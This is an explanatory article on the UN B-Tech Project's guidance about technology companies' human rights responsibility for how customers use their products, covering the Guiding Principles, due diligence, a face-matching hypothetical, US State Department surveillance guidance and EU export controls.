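# UN B-Tech Project guidance on the end-use and dual-use risks of technology products

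## The UN Guiding Principles and the start of B-Tech, 2011 to 2019

The Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) launched the B-Tech Project in 2019 to explain how the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to companies that make and sell digital technology. Much of the project's guidance concerns harm that happens after a product has left the company, such as when a government buys monitoring software and uses it against its critics, or a user broadcasts a killing over a video service. Although the company did not commit the abuse and may have broken no law, B-Tech holds that it should have looked for such uses in advance and acted on what it found. This view comes from the Guiding Principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011.

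### A standard and not a treaty

John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, developed the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) over six years of research and consultation. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in resolution 17/4 of 16 June 2011, according to a 2022 OHCHR report to the Council. The document sets out 31 principles, each with a short commentary, under three "pillars".

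Pillar I is the duty of states to protect people from abuse by others, including companies. A state is not automatically responsible for abuse by a private company, but it may breach its own obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress that abuse. Pillar II is the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, which means not infringing them and addressing any harm they are involved in. Pillar III is access to remedy for victims through courts, other public complaints bodies and companies' own grievance procedures.

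The Guiding Principles are not a treaty. Ruggie wrote in the opening pages that they should not be read as creating new obligations in international law, and he left questions of legal liability largely to national courts. But he also described the corporate responsibility to respect human rights as a standard of conduct for all companies everywhere, one that exists "over and above compliance with national laws". In an interpretive guide prepared with Ruggie, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012), OHCHR considered whether this responsibility is therefore optional. It concluded that it is not, because national law already covers many of the same wrongs and a company that falls short can face legal, financial and reputational consequences. This answer is weaker than it sounds, since each of those consequences depends on a legislature, court, investor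 or customer choosing to impose it.

Complicity is the area where the standard comes closest to hard law. Most countries prohibit complicity in a crime, and some can prosecute companies for it. In international criminal law, the usual test is whether someone knowingly gave practical help or encouragement that had a substantial effect on the crime. In Principle 23, Ruggie therefore advised companies to treat the risk of causing or contributing to gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance wherever they operate.

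### Principle 13 and the customer

B-Tech's argument relies mostly on Principle 13. Under part (a), companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm through their own activities, and Ruggie counted omissions as activities. Under part (b), they should also seek to prevent or mitigate harm that is "directly linked to their operations, products or services by their business relationships ...".

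The word "customer" does not appear there, but the definitions of the terms used include customers. The phrase "products or services" extends the company's responsibility beyond its own premises to what it sells. Ruggie's commentary defines "business relationships" to include business partners, entities in the company's value chain, and any other "non-State or State entity" directly linked to its operations, products or services. The United Nations' 2012 guide defined the value chain to include both a company's suppliers and those who receive its products. A ministry that buys a surveillance system is therefore in the seller's value chain, and it is covered even though it is part of a government. Ruggie (2016) confirmed this reading in a letter that referred to entities "up and down their value chains".

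The wording fits a private person who downloads an app less well, because "entity" and "relationship" suit an organisation with a contract better than one of a million anonymous users. In a good practice note on product misuse, the UN Global Compact, a UN initiative for companies that commit to ten principles of conduct, nonetheless read part (b) as covering end users too. Few companies had recognised this. A search done for the note in May 2015 found the phrase "product misuse" in only a handful of 37,694 company reports, and some of those companies dismissed the problem as exceptional or beyond their control. The search would have missed companies that used other words, but interviews with business representatives supported the finding.

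What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved. The United Nations guide has examples for each case:

- A company *causes* a harm when it inflicts the harm through its own activities, as when a restaurant routinely discriminates against customers by race. It should stop, and provide or cooperate in a remedy.
- A company *contributes* when its conduct helps or pushes someone else to do harm. A buyer changes an order at the last minute, keeps the old price and deadline, and so drives the supplier to break labour standards. The buyer should end its contribution, use its influence to reduce whatever harm remains, and take part in the remedy.
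- A company is *directly linked* when it has not contributed but its product, service or operations tie it to the harm through a business relationship. Clinics use medical scans to identify female foetuses, so that parents who want boys can abort them. The company behind the scans should try to get the practice stopped, but it owes no remedy.

The scanning case is effectively an end-use problem, and OHCHR classified it as direct linkage. Building and maintaining a detention camp where inmates allegedly suffered inhumane treatment was also a service to a customer, but OHCHR classified it as contribution, while cautioning that these were accusations. A seller can therefore fall into either category, and the difference matters because only a company that has caused or contributed to a harm is expected to help remedy it.

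Ruggie described the line between contribution and linkage as a continuum. He said a company's position on it depends on how far it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, how far it knew or should have known about it, and how good its mitigation efforts were. If the scanner company learns what certain clinics are doing and keeps selling to them without objecting, it moves from linkage towards contribution, even though neither the machine nor the sale has changed. Companies therefore have a reason to investigate their customers, since ignorance does not protect them if they should have known about the harm.

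### Due diligence, leverage and severity

The method for finding and handling such risks is human rights due diligence, which Principle 17 divides into four steps. The company assesses its actual and potential impacts on people, builds the findings into its decisions and actions, tracks whether the action worked, and communicates what it has done. These are risks to other people, so an ordinary corporate risk register, which lists dangers to the company, is not enough.

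Ruggie's commentary explains the steps in more detail. A company should assess risks as early as possible, because the terms of a contract can already raise or lower them, and repeat the assessment before launching a product, before entering a new market and when local conditions change. It should consult the people who may be harmed, or credible independent experts if it cannot reach them. To act on the findings, it should give someone in the firm the responsibility and the budget. To track its response, it needs indicators and feedback from inside and outside the firm. It should report formally where there is a risk of severe harm. A company with thousands of customers does not have to vet every one. It may start where the risk is greatest, for instance because of where certain clients operate. Taking these steps helps a company answer a lawsuit but does not by itself absolve it of liability.

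*Leverage* is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. A company should use any leverage it has and, if it lacks leverage, try to gain some, such as by offering training or incentives or by acting together with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether its departure would itself hurt people. The UN Global Compact gave the example of an ultrasound machine maker that pulls out of a country to stop sex-selective abortion, which also takes the machine away from patients who need it for their health. If the company stays while the abuse goes on, it should be able to show continuing efforts to reduce it, and be prepared to accept the consequences of the connection. A seller's leverage over a buyer is often strongest before the sale, which is another reason to assess early.

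Under Principle 24, companies that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreparable. Principle 14 defines severity by scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediability (how hard it is to restore the victims to their earlier position). A harm can qualify as severe on one of these alone. In the 2012 guide, the United Nations added that severity outweighs probability, which departs from ordinary risk assessment, and that it matters more than the size of the firm. A minerals trader with fewer than ten staff may need serious safeguards if it buys from a conflict zone. By the same logic, a very small software company may need them if a client could use its product to cause severe harm.

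### End-use and dual-use

*End-use* is B-Tech's term for what customers and users do with a product or service. OHCHR explained the term in its 2022 report to the UN Human Rights Council, writing that companies must anticipate and address harms related to the use of what they sell. The term covers both proper use and misuse of any kind of product.

The term *dual-use* comes from export control law, which requires exporters of certain goods to apply to the state for a licence. It refers to items with both civilian and military uses, including some computers, sensors, lasers and policing equipment. As the UN Global Compact pointed out, a government therefore makes the final decision on the sale, often based on national security or geopolitics and not necessarily on human rights.

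The two ideas overlap, but export control applies to an item when it crosses a border, whereas responsibility for end-use covers what people do with the item for as long as they do it. An ultrasound scanner, for example, can be used in a grave abuse even though it has no military application. An export licence does not discharge the company's responsibility, which goes beyond compliance with national law. The range of items in the export-control category is also changing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that technologies once classed as civilian may need to be reclassified as dual-use, taking facial recognition as its case.

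B-Tech favours the term "end-use" over "dual-use". "Dual-use" does not appear in OHCHR's published summary of the project's scoping paper, its 2019 session note for the Internet Governance Forum, or its 2021 description of the project's group for companies. "End-use" appears in the title of OHCHR's December 2020 paper, *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use*. One investor group's reply to the 2019 consultation uses "dual-use", but only to describe SIPRI's field of expertise. On this evidence, people who speak of B-Tech's guidance on dual-use are applying a term from export law to something the project treats as one part of end-use.

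### How B-Tech began

OHCHR held informal consultations in the spring of 2019 and presented a draft scoping paper in Tunis that June, alongside RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. In August OHCHR (2019) invited written comments by 2 September. It published the final paper on 15 November.

OHCHR's *UN Human Rights Business & Human Rights in Technology scoping paper* (2019) sets out three tasks for the Office: to show what responsible conduct looks like in developing, applying, selling and using digital technology, to guide governments towards a sensible mix of regulation and incentives, and to develop workable models of remedy. It divides the work into four focus areas: business models, due diligence and end-use, accountability and remedy, and states' regulatory response.

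The paper covers use by "corporate, government and non-governmental actors, including individual users". The list is this wide because of the range of harms OHCHR had in view, which it set out in the Internet Governance Forum session note *Business and Human Rights in Technology Project* (2019). Governments carry out state surveillance, algorithmic discrimination in hiring is largely the work of employers who have bought a tool, and the live broadcast of the Christchurch terrorist attack and online violence against women involve individuals. Guidance that covered only corporate clients, or only repressive governments, would have missed many of the harms that prompted the project.

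Investors who replied to the draft thought the part on end use was overdue. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights, a network whose members represented 3.5 trillion US dollars in assets, reported in its *UN Human Rights B-Tech Project Consultation* (2019) that some technology companies saw little or no responsibility for what end-users did. The Alliance warned OHCHR to be wary of companies that say they are too far removed from the user, or have too little power, to prevent harm. It also objected to sorting government clients into democratic and oppressive ones, and wanted due diligence on all of them. Shareholder support was limited. At Amazon in 2019, a resolution asking for a risk assessment of facial recognition won 27% support, and one asking for a halt to sales until such an assessment was done won 2.5%.

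Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, complained in its reply, *UN Human Rights Business and Human Rights in Technology Project (B-Tech)*, that no representative from the region took part in the RightsCon consultation, though dozens of Latin American groups were at the conference. The consultation left the four focus areas unchanged. B-Tech later opened a workstream for Africa, but the list of the project's activities in the magazine UN Today includes no equivalent for Latin America.

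### Working with companies, states and civil society

B-Tech works by publishing guidance, advising on what the Principles mean and bringing people together. Its closest contact with industry is the Community of Practice, a small group of company representatives that began meeting in confidence in May 2021, according to OHCHR's *B-Tech launches Community of Practice with tech company representatives* (2021). Twelve companies took part that year: Apple, Cisco, Cloudflare, Ericsson, Facebook, Google, HPE, Microsoft, Salesforce, Twitter, Verizon and Vodafone. Each nominates two people, attends online sessions on specific parts of due diligence and remedy, and sends its chief executive or another senior executive to a yearly dialogue with the High Commissioner. Two or three outside experts join each core session as "critical friends", and the project publishes short notes and case studies that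 don't name the companies.

The Tech Company Community of Practice is also meant to inform B-Tech's guidance on end-use, according to OHCHR's *B-Tech presents the Tech Company Community of Practice (CoP)* (2021). Because its discussions are confidential, companies probably speak more frankly about what goes wrong after a sale than they would at a public hearing, but outsiders cannot tell how far the companies have shaped the standards by which others will judge them. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights anticipated this problem in 2019, when it asked OHCHR to take and disclose measures to keep consultations with companies from disproportionately influencing the final guidance.

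B-Tech also works with governments and civil society. B-Tech and the Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian law and human rights, presented 30 experts from government, business, universities, civil society and other bodies with a draft paper on the state's duty to protect, according to the Academy's *Bridging Governance Gaps in the Age of Technology*. In a working group, civil society organisations and technology companies discuss how to give affected people a say in the design and use of products, and public webinars reach firms outside the Community of Practice. States renewed the mandate in the UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023), a resolution adopted without a vote. It repeats the substance of Principle 13 and asks OHCHR to continue its work on technology companies, expressly including artificial intelligence.

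## The two papers on end-use, 2020

In 2020 the B-Tech Project published a series of short "foundational papers" on how the UN Guiding Principles apply to technology companies. OHCHR addressed them to industry leaders, investors, civil society and governments, and intended them to frame a discussion that would lead to more detailed guidance. Two of the papers are about end-use. One explains how to find the risks, and the other explains how to act on them. Both were still forthcoming in July, and the Business and Human Rights Centre, which collects documents on company conduct, listed them on 14 December.

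OHCHR's *Key characteristics of business respect for human rights* (2020) sets out the general demand behind the two papers, that companies should anticipate harm from their products and services and act to prevent it. OHCHR warned against seeing this as a "simplistic compliance exercise", because a company that takes it seriously will have to improve its designs, pursue new research and work with competitors, governments and civil society. A compliance team usually sees a sale after engineers have decided what the product can do.

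OHCHR's *Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks*, from July 2020, instead addresses harm that comes from how a company earns its money. For example, a social media firm may depend on advertising and use algorithms that hold users' attention but also spread abuse. Such a firm has no rogue customer to find or cut off, and it may have to change its business model if safeguards do not work.

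### Finding and ranking the risks

In the paper on identifying risks, OHCHR asked companies to begin by considering every human right and every activity through which a product might harm someone: design, development, promotion, sale, licensing, contracting and use. Technology companies tend to think of privacy and free expression, but other rights can also be at risk. Critics of short-term rental platforms, for instance, blame them for rising rents and a shrinking stock of homes, which concern the right to housing and would not be identified in a privacy review.

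The list of activities is long because people in different parts of a company make choices that affect later use. Engineers decide whether a camera system keeps the faces it cannot match. Marketers decide which customers to approach and which uses to show them, and lawyers decide whether the licence lets the seller switch the product off. A company that only vets its customers would overlook most of these choices.

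A review that wide turns up more risks than anyone can handle at once. Handling them is harder still for the companies OHCHR had in mind, whose products work "at scale, almost anywhere" and are used by many public bodies, firms and individuals. A maker of interception equipment with six ministries as clients can study each one, but a company that rents out face recognition online to anyone with a bank card does not know who most of its users are, so it cannot examine them one by one. It has to start by asking which uses would do the most damage and who could attempt them.

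Companies should therefore give priority to the harms that are most serious, most widespread or most lasting, whatever the size of the contract. These are the three parts of severity in the Guiding Principles, and two harms can rank differently on each. An app that leaks the whereabouts of ten million people may do slight harm to nearly all of them, while a tool that helps a secret police force find forty dissidents may lead to torture. The Guiding Principles contain no formula for comparing the two, but a harm can be severe on one measure alone, so a company with both problems would have to address both early.

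The best source for a working method is advice that OHCHR gave in 2017 to BankTrack, an organisation that monitors banks. Banks also have more clients than they can study. OHCHR recommended that a bank screen everything lightly, identify in general terms which sectors, clients and countries carry the worst risks, and then study those closely. If a severe risk is already obvious, the bank should start there immediately. Once it has dealt with the worst risks, it should move down the list. If a low-ranked risk turns into real harm before the bank reaches it, OHCHR accepted that the bank has not necessarily fallen short, provided it can show that it took reasonable steps. The bank should then look into the case and may have to change its ranking.

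A company can rank only the risks it has thought of. *Business Model Red Flags* (2026), a guide from Shift, a non-profit that specialises in the Guiding Principles, notes that people can misuse a product in a vast number of ways, many of them not obvious. Commercial secrecy can also strongly discourage companies from finding and discussing the risks of their own technology, as OHCHR conceded in the business-model paper.

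Consulting outsiders is meant to counter both problems, and OHCHR asked companies to do it before and after ranking their risks. Beforehand, people affected by a technology can describe uses that its engineers never imagined. Afterwards, the company has to explain to them why it ranked one risk above another, which makes it harder to quietly move an awkward but profitable customer down the list. In November 2020, the UN's committee on racial discrimination similarly advised companies that sell surveillance products to the police to routinely consult legal experts, sociologists and computer scientists, according to Biometric Update's *UN says nations need to ensure biometrics firms aren't part of rights abuses*.

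### Stopping a harm or trying to influence it

Once a company has ranked its risks, it needs to work out its part in each. ECCHR's *Downstream due diligence in practice* (2023), a policy paper from a legal organisation in Berlin, puts this step before the choice of customer checks and contract terms. This order makes sense because a company's part in a risk determines what it must do about it.

OHCHR's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) restates the basic rule that a company should stop or prevent harm it causes or contributes to, and should try to influence whoever is responsible for harm it is only linked to. It adds that a company may be causing or contributing to harm even when someone else uses its product to do the harm.

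That is the most demanding part of the paper for a software company. OHCHR's view is that a seller can contribute to a customer's abuse, although it is natural to see misuse as the customer's act and the seller as linked to it at most. If the seller has contributed, a written warning to the customer is not enough.

"Stop or prevent" is too demanding if taken literally, since a software firm cannot order a police force to stop arresting people. But the firm can end its own contribution by withdrawing a feature, refusing an update or closing an account.

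### What turns a link into a contribution

The line between contribution and linkage had already caused a dispute in banking. In early 2017 the Thun Group, which brought together eleven large banks including Barclays and Deutsche Bank, argued that a bank generally causes or contributes to harm only through its own activities, such as how it treats its staff. On this view, a bank would only be linked to harm a client did with a loan, and would never owe anyone a remedy for it. Ruggie (2017), in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, replied that the Guiding Principles gave no basis for this. His example was a general loan to a private prison company accused of severe abuses. A bank that makes the loan without investigating thoroughly or imposing strict conditions is "squarely in 'contribution' territory".

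OHCHR's 2022 report to the UN Human Rights Council includes design, development, marketing, sale or licensing, and deployment in a technology company's "own activities". A technology company would therefore have difficulty using the banks' argument to claim that its own activities end when the product ships.

The fullest official test is in OHCHR's advice to BankTrack. OHCHR wrote it for corporate and investment banks, so applying it to software is an analogy, but the categories are the same. The first question is whether the company's conduct alone was enough to produce the harm. If so, the company caused it. If not, the next question is whether the company *incentivised* the harm through a specific act or decision that made the client more likely to do it. Having the client is not enough. The banking example is advice to cut costs on a building project in a way that makes nearby communities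 much more likely to lose their livelihoods. In software, the nearest equivalent is promotion, such as a sales demonstration that teaches officers to pick out individuals in a protest march.

A company may also have *facilitated* the harm by adding to the conditions that made it possible. A loan is not wrong in itself, but a bank that knew or should have known of a risk, and did nothing to make the client address it, has made the abuse easier. If the bank knew of the risk and took reasonable steps against it, it is in principle only linked to the harm, even if the harm still happens. OHCHR explained that contribution depends on what the bank did or failed to do. If it depended on the outcome, even a careful bank would have contributed to every harm connected with its loans. A trivial or minor effect may not count as contribution.

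So two firms could sell the same product to the same ministry, and the same people could suffer, but only the careless firm would owe them a remedy. That is defensible, because it gives firms a reason to be careful. But it depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable", which OHCHR left to the circumstances of each case. OHCHR expected disputes to be handled through dialogue with the people affected or through a grievance procedure. A bank that denies contributing must cooperate with such procedures in good faith, but it need not provide a remedy until a court or another binding process obliges it to. Someone jailed by a foreign police force may wait a very long time for that.

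A company that later learns of an abuse and does nothing moves closer to contributing to it, as the scanner company does if it keeps selling to the clinics. OHCHR set no deadline for responding, but suggested that the company could raise the matter with the client's leadership, persuade other firms to join in, or make further business depend on a change. A lack of leverage limits what the company can do about the harm but does not remove its connection to it.

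The comparison with banks does not hold for product design, because a software company decides what its product will recognise, store and report, while a bank does not shape money to suit one use over another. OHCHR named product design first among the activities to check. In *Human Rights Due Diligence of Products and Services*, BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on sustainability, says that some products, including some uses of live facial recognition, may be incompatible with human rights standards even when the customer uses them correctly. A company selling such a product cannot use the usual defence that the tool is harmless and the customer's decision does the damage. If it sold the product knowingly, it would seem to be more than linked to the result.

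Shift treats sales to the general public separately from sales to known customers. Its example of contribution with a known customer is a firm that sets up a shell company to hide its sales of surveillance technology to repressive governments. In sales to the public, the concern is foreseeable misuse by a minority of users. A company that knows or should know of this misuse could be contributing to the harm those users do to others if it neither adapts the product nor tries to reduce the risk in some other way, such as through warnings or terms of use. This approach avoids a difficulty with Principle 13, whose term "business relationships" fits anonymous users poorly. A company that contributes through its own design choices is responsible under part (a) of the principle, whether or not it has a relationship with the person who misused the product.

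### An illustration: face-matching software for the police

In a hypothetical case, a firm sells face-matching software to a police force. The software compares a photograph with a database of named faces and returns the most likely matches. Officers use it to identify and arrest people who took part in a peaceful march.

Suppose first that the firm checked the force's record and found nothing alarming, sold the software for missing-person and serious-crime cases, banned its use on peaceful gatherings and required a log of every search. One unit broke the rules, and the firm heard about it from a journalist. The firm is *linked* to the arrests. It should now use whatever leverage it has, by taking the logs to the chief of police, suspending the unit's accounts and holding back updates until the force changes its practice. If nothing works, it should consider ending the contract, after asking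 who would suffer if, for example, the search for missing children lost the tool. It does not owe the marchers a remedy, though it can press the police to provide one. If it renews the licence a year later with nothing changed, this answer will no longer hold.

Now suppose the sales team knew the force had a history of arresting demonstrators and used footage of a march in its pitch, the engineers tuned the software for crowds, and the contract set no limits. The firm has *contributed* to the harm by encouraging the use and ignoring a risk it knew about. It should withdraw the crowd function and stop supporting this use, then press the police to release the people they are holding and delete the matches. It also owes the marchers a share of the remedy, which might include compensation and an apology. Under the BankTrack advice, there is no fixed formula for that share, and the police keep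 their own responsibility. The firm does not necessarily have to pay for everything just because no one else is willing to, since that would reward the police for denying responsibility.

In the last version, the firm built its face database by copying millions of pictures from social media without asking anyone. This violates the privacy of the people pictured even before an officer runs a search, and the firm alone has *caused* that harm. It should stop collecting pictures, delete those it has and provide a remedy to the people affected. The firm could also be contributing to or linked to the separate harm of the arrests, depending on the facts in the other two versions, so one company can have different responsibilities for different harms from a single product.

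### The State Department's guidance on surveillance products

The US State Department (2020) published its own guidance on sales of this kind on 30 September, based on the UN Guiding Principles. The guidance is for US businesses that sell products that can monitor people or collect sensitive data about them, whether or not the maker intended this, to foreign governments or private bodies close to them. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills noted that it creates no obligations under US law. According to another law firm, Ropes & Gray, it took two years to prepare and is especially useful for sales that need no export licence.

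The seller should first ask whether collecting or analysing data about identifiable people is the product's main purpose or an inherent capability, whether a buyer could use the product that way without modification, and whether it is a critical component of a larger system that does so. It should then examine the buyer, if possible the particular agency and not just the country. It should read reports on the agency's human rights record, consider asking US embassies and local organisations, and find out how close the agency is to the security services. It should also review the country's surveillance laws and who oversees them, and check whether a reseller might pass the product on.

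Ropes & Gray reproduced the department's warning signs, among them:

- reports that someone has already misused a similar product;
- armed conflict in the region, or the detention of journalists and members of minorities;
- no independent court or other body to oversee data collection;
- laws that require companies to keep data inside the country, or state control of internet providers;
- signs that the named buyer will not be the only user.

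No single sign means that the seller must drop the deal. It should weigh each one together with the others and the context.

The safeguards are more concrete than anything in B-Tech's short statements of principle. Before the sale, the company can remove certain capabilities, write limits on use into the contract, and reserve the right to end it if the company finds, in its sole judgement, that the buyer is misusing the technology. The department favoured cloud access over installation on the buyer's own machines, and expiring licence keys over permanent ones, because both let the seller end the buyer's access. After the sale, the company should repeat its review before any renewal and whenever political changes in the country could lead to misuse. If it receives a credible and significant complaint, it should disable the product remotely or limit upgrades and support until it has investigated.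 Anyone should be able to report misuse anonymously.

These measures help clarify what counts as a reasonable step, which OHCHR left open. A firm that had taken most of them could make a good case that it was only linked to a customer's abuse, which would be difficult for a firm that had taken none.

The department's approach is narrower in other ways. Its guidance does not cover a US company that sells face-matching software to a US police force, while B-Tech's papers fully cover such a sale. Its advice to tailor products is for sales to countries with a poor record on rights and legality, which is close to the sorting of governments that the Investor Alliance for Human Rights objected to in 2019. The department also listed, among the factors to consider, whether the buyer could easily get the product elsewhere. That affects how much a refusal would achieve, but under the Guiding Principles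 it does not change the seller's own involvement.

The US State Department's language is also softer. A company that expects a buyer to misuse its product should "consider whether to participate in, or continue to participate in, transactions", whereas OHCHR expects a contributing company to stop its contribution. The department was specific about disclosure, however, and wanted companies to report publicly at least once a year on their due diligence, credible complaints and how they resolved them. This would give outsiders some means of judging whether a seller's safeguards worked.

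## The report to the Human Rights Council and the objections, from 2021

The reasoning of the 2020 papers entered an official UN document two years later. In resolution 47/23 of 2021, the UN Human Rights Council asked OHCHR to consult experts on how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies and to report back. OHCHR called for submissions on 22 December 2021, received 38 replies, and held discussions on 7 and 8 March 2022, according to its *Summary of consultation on the practical application of the Guiding Principles* (2022). End-use was one of the four themes, as the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission to UN Human Rights on the Practical Applications of UNGPs* (2022) shows. The Initiative is an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics.

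The resulting report was OHCHR's *The practical application of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (A/HRC/50/56), dated 21 April 2022. OHCHR acknowledged in it that much of its substance draws on the B-Tech papers. The report does not bind states or companies, but it has more standing than the project's own guidance because the Council's member states formally requested it.

### Why the report concentrates on use

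In mining and garment manufacturing, much of the harm happens during production. OHCHR argued that digital technologies are different because "it is mostly in their use that human rights harms will manifest". It gave two examples of customers misusing a product: an employer that uses social networking tools to monitor and intimidate staff, and a state that uses technology for surveillance outside any legal process. The employer example is more awkward for the industry because the tool is ordinary, the buyer is a private firm and no licensing office would review the sale.

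Because circumstances change after a sale, OHCHR repeated the Guiding Principles' call for reassessment before a new activity or relationship, before major decisions, when the company's environment changes or is about to change, and periodically while the activity or relationship lasts.

A firm that supplies an employer's messaging software should assess the risks before signing the contract, and again before adding a feature that ranks staff by how much they write. A strike at the client would be another reason to reassess them. Even if nothing happens, the firm should check from time to time, though OHCHR set no interval. A supplier that hosts the service and renews the contract every year has more opportunities to do this than one that sold a permanent copy years ago and may have lost touch with the buyer.

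OHCHR also told the UN Human Rights Council that companies should pay special attention to people at heightened risk, such as children, ethnic minorities and human rights defenders. It conceded that rights can conflict and that a measure to prevent one harm may cause another. It offered no rule for such cases and referred companies to the experience of human rights specialists.

### Products sold through resellers

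Many hardware and software makers do not sell directly to the people who use their products. For example, a distributor buys the servers, an integrator combines them with another firm's software, and a reseller sells the bundle to a ministry whose name the maker may never learn. The maker can then say it has no customer to assess.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), a member of B-Tech's Community of Practice, paid the consultancy BSR to write guidance on this problem. BSR's *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels* states that the Guiding Principles apply to every company in the chain. Distributors and resellers are therefore themselves responsible for examining end-use, and a maker cannot meet its own responsibility unless they do.

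To find out why this seldom happens, BSR interviewed sales and compliance staff at HPE and a second company, along with several distributors and resellers that work with both. BSR's *Developing Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Technology Sales Channels* describes mostly practical obstacles. Companies have many partners, some of which do not stay in the market for long, and one sale often mixes products from several makers. Sales staff are under pressure to close deals, and neither they nor the compliance lawyers tend to know much about human rights. BSR recommended that companies identify the uses most likely to involve severe abuse, flag sales that might lead to them, and pass information back along the chain. It wrote separate advice for makers, distributors and resellers, based on how much influence each has.

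This divides the work without guaranteeing that anyone does it. The reseller knows the most about the customer but also stands to lose the sale. BSR called the problem unsolved, and the results it reported at HPE were greater awareness and more internal support, not refused orders. Even so, the objection is weaker for a maker of interception equipment, which would struggle to plead ignorance if it never asked its distributors who the buyer was, than for a maker of ordinary laptops.

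### Unpublished checks and overworked critics

Outsiders have to rely on a company's own account of how it investigates its customers. OHCHR reported that the submissions showed a lack of detailed public information about how technology companies conduct due diligence, which made it hard to judge whether the process works. Some companies had begun to publish transparency reports, but surveillance companies were becoming less open.

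The transparency reports typically count government requests for user data and content removal, so they don't show what a state bought. Impact assessments of particular products are more useful here, and a few companies publish them.

OHCHR replied by pointing to public rankings, such as the Ranking Digital Rights index, as "a very useful compass". A ranking can embarrass a company that publishes nothing, but it cannot reveal the customers the company hides. Mandatory reporting would do more, and elsewhere in the report OHCHR asked states to encourage such disclosure and, where appropriate, require it, with standards that would let outsiders compare companies' actions.

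Companies send repeated consultation requests to the same few civil society organisations, which exhausts the organisations' staff and budgets. Meanwhile, many companies have no direct contact with the people most at risk, especially in the global South. OHCHR did not really answer this complaint. It also asked companies to involve outsiders at every step of due diligence, which would add to the same groups' work if each company did so separately. Companies that sell similar products to similar customers could hold joint consultations and pay participants for their time, but someone would have to organise them.

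### Whether a voluntary standard can restrain sales to governments

One objection is that the Guiding Principles are voluntary, so a surveillance company can ignore them without breaking the law and may lose a valuable contract if it follows them. In 2022, eleven years after the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles, OHCHR told the Council that much of the technology sector had not engaged with the human rights risks of its activities.

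In its *Submission to the UN report on the application of the UNGPs*, the campaign group Privacy International described a systemic lack of transparency and accountability in the industry, particularly in its dealings with public authorities. It proposed concrete measures for both the companies' own activities and governments' use of their products. Covering both makes sense, because a supplier's promise offers little protection if the agency that buys the product is not accountable.

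In its report to the UN Human Rights Council, OHCHR replied that the Guiding Principles never relied on goodwill alone. Principle 3 calls for a "smart mix" of voluntary and mandatory measures. States can pass due diligence laws and require due diligence from the technology companies that supply them. Some already make export credit, which is public financial support for sales abroad, partly conditional on due diligence.

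That last measure works only if the government wants safeguards. OHCHR gave the example of public health, where a state can insist on apps that protect privacy. But it also noted the debate during the COVID-19 pandemic over states demanding data and functions from the companies behind contact-tracing apps. A ministry that wants to watch its critics will not write safeguards into the tender, so the pressure has to come from elsewhere, usually the seller's home state.

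Some of those consulted warned the UN Human Rights Council that laws with vague definitions, heavy penalties for individual employees, or tight deadlines for removing content may push companies into violating their users' rights. B-Tech was therefore developing a tool to help lawmakers check whether a draft law is consistent with the Guiding Principles.

### The arms sector and the export licence

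States have had mandatory controls on military and dual-use products for decades, but the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a body of independent experts appointed by the Council, concluded that the law is not enough to manage the risks of how these products are used. Its information note, *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector*, defines the sector broadly enough to include many companies that would not think of themselves as arms makers. Besides manufacturers of weapons and their components, it covers businesses whose products have both military and non-military applications, such as cloud services and operating systems that armed forces may use in or together with weapons, satellite positioning systems, and surveillance equipment with both combat and non-combat uses. The definition also includes brokers, carriers, banks and insurers.

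A cloud provider that serves an army is therefore in the sector, at least for that work. It need not do as much as a missile maker, because the Working Group wanted each company's effort to match its place in the value chain and its risk of causing or contributing to abuse.

The Working Group wanted companies to conduct due diligence "in all cases, regardless of export licence decisions by States". It rejected the argument, which many arms companies make, that a licence from their home state is enough. The argument has some merit, since a licensing office may know far more about a foreign army than a software firm does. But the Working Group compared the sector with pharmaceuticals, where companies also need licences and have accepted a separate responsibility under the Guiding Principles.

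The Working Group also gave reasons to doubt the licences. Governments depend on arms companies for their own defence, value the jobs they provide and use exports to keep allies close. The usual legal test, a "clear" or "overriding" risk of serious violations, lets governments approve a sale even when nobody disputes that the buyer is committing abuses. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 does not specifically mention dual-use goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of states coordinates its control lists, covers surveillance equipment but is not legally binding. Court challenges often fail before reaching the merits. A French appeals court, for instance, held that courts cannot review licensing decisions because they are part of foreign policy.

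### EU export control

In 2021, the European Union revised its export rules in Regulation 2021/821, which controls software and technology sent electronically as well as physical goods. According to SIPRI, the EU has added five categories of cyber-surveillance tools to its control list since 2013, but all are designed specifically for police and intelligence agencies. "Truly dual-use" technologies, which have legitimate civilian uses but can be repurposed for surveillance, were not on the list as of October 2024. States feared disrupting the trade in legitimate security tools.

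Article 5 of the regulation is meant to fill some of this gap with a "catch-all" control on cyber-surveillance items that are not on the list but may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. A licensing authority can tell an exporter that it needs a licence. An exporter that learns of such an intended use through its own due diligence must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

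This comes closer to B-Tech's idea of end-use than anything else in EU export law, but the definitions narrow it considerably. The Council of the EU's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) limit the control to items designed mainly for the covert surveillance of people, which excludes products for billing, marketing or network security. "Aware" means positive knowledge of the intended misuse, and the possibility of misuse is not enough. The exporter may not simply avoid finding out, since the Council expects it to take steps to learn what it needs to assess the risk. The Guiding Principles still set a higher standard, because they also cover what a company should have known.

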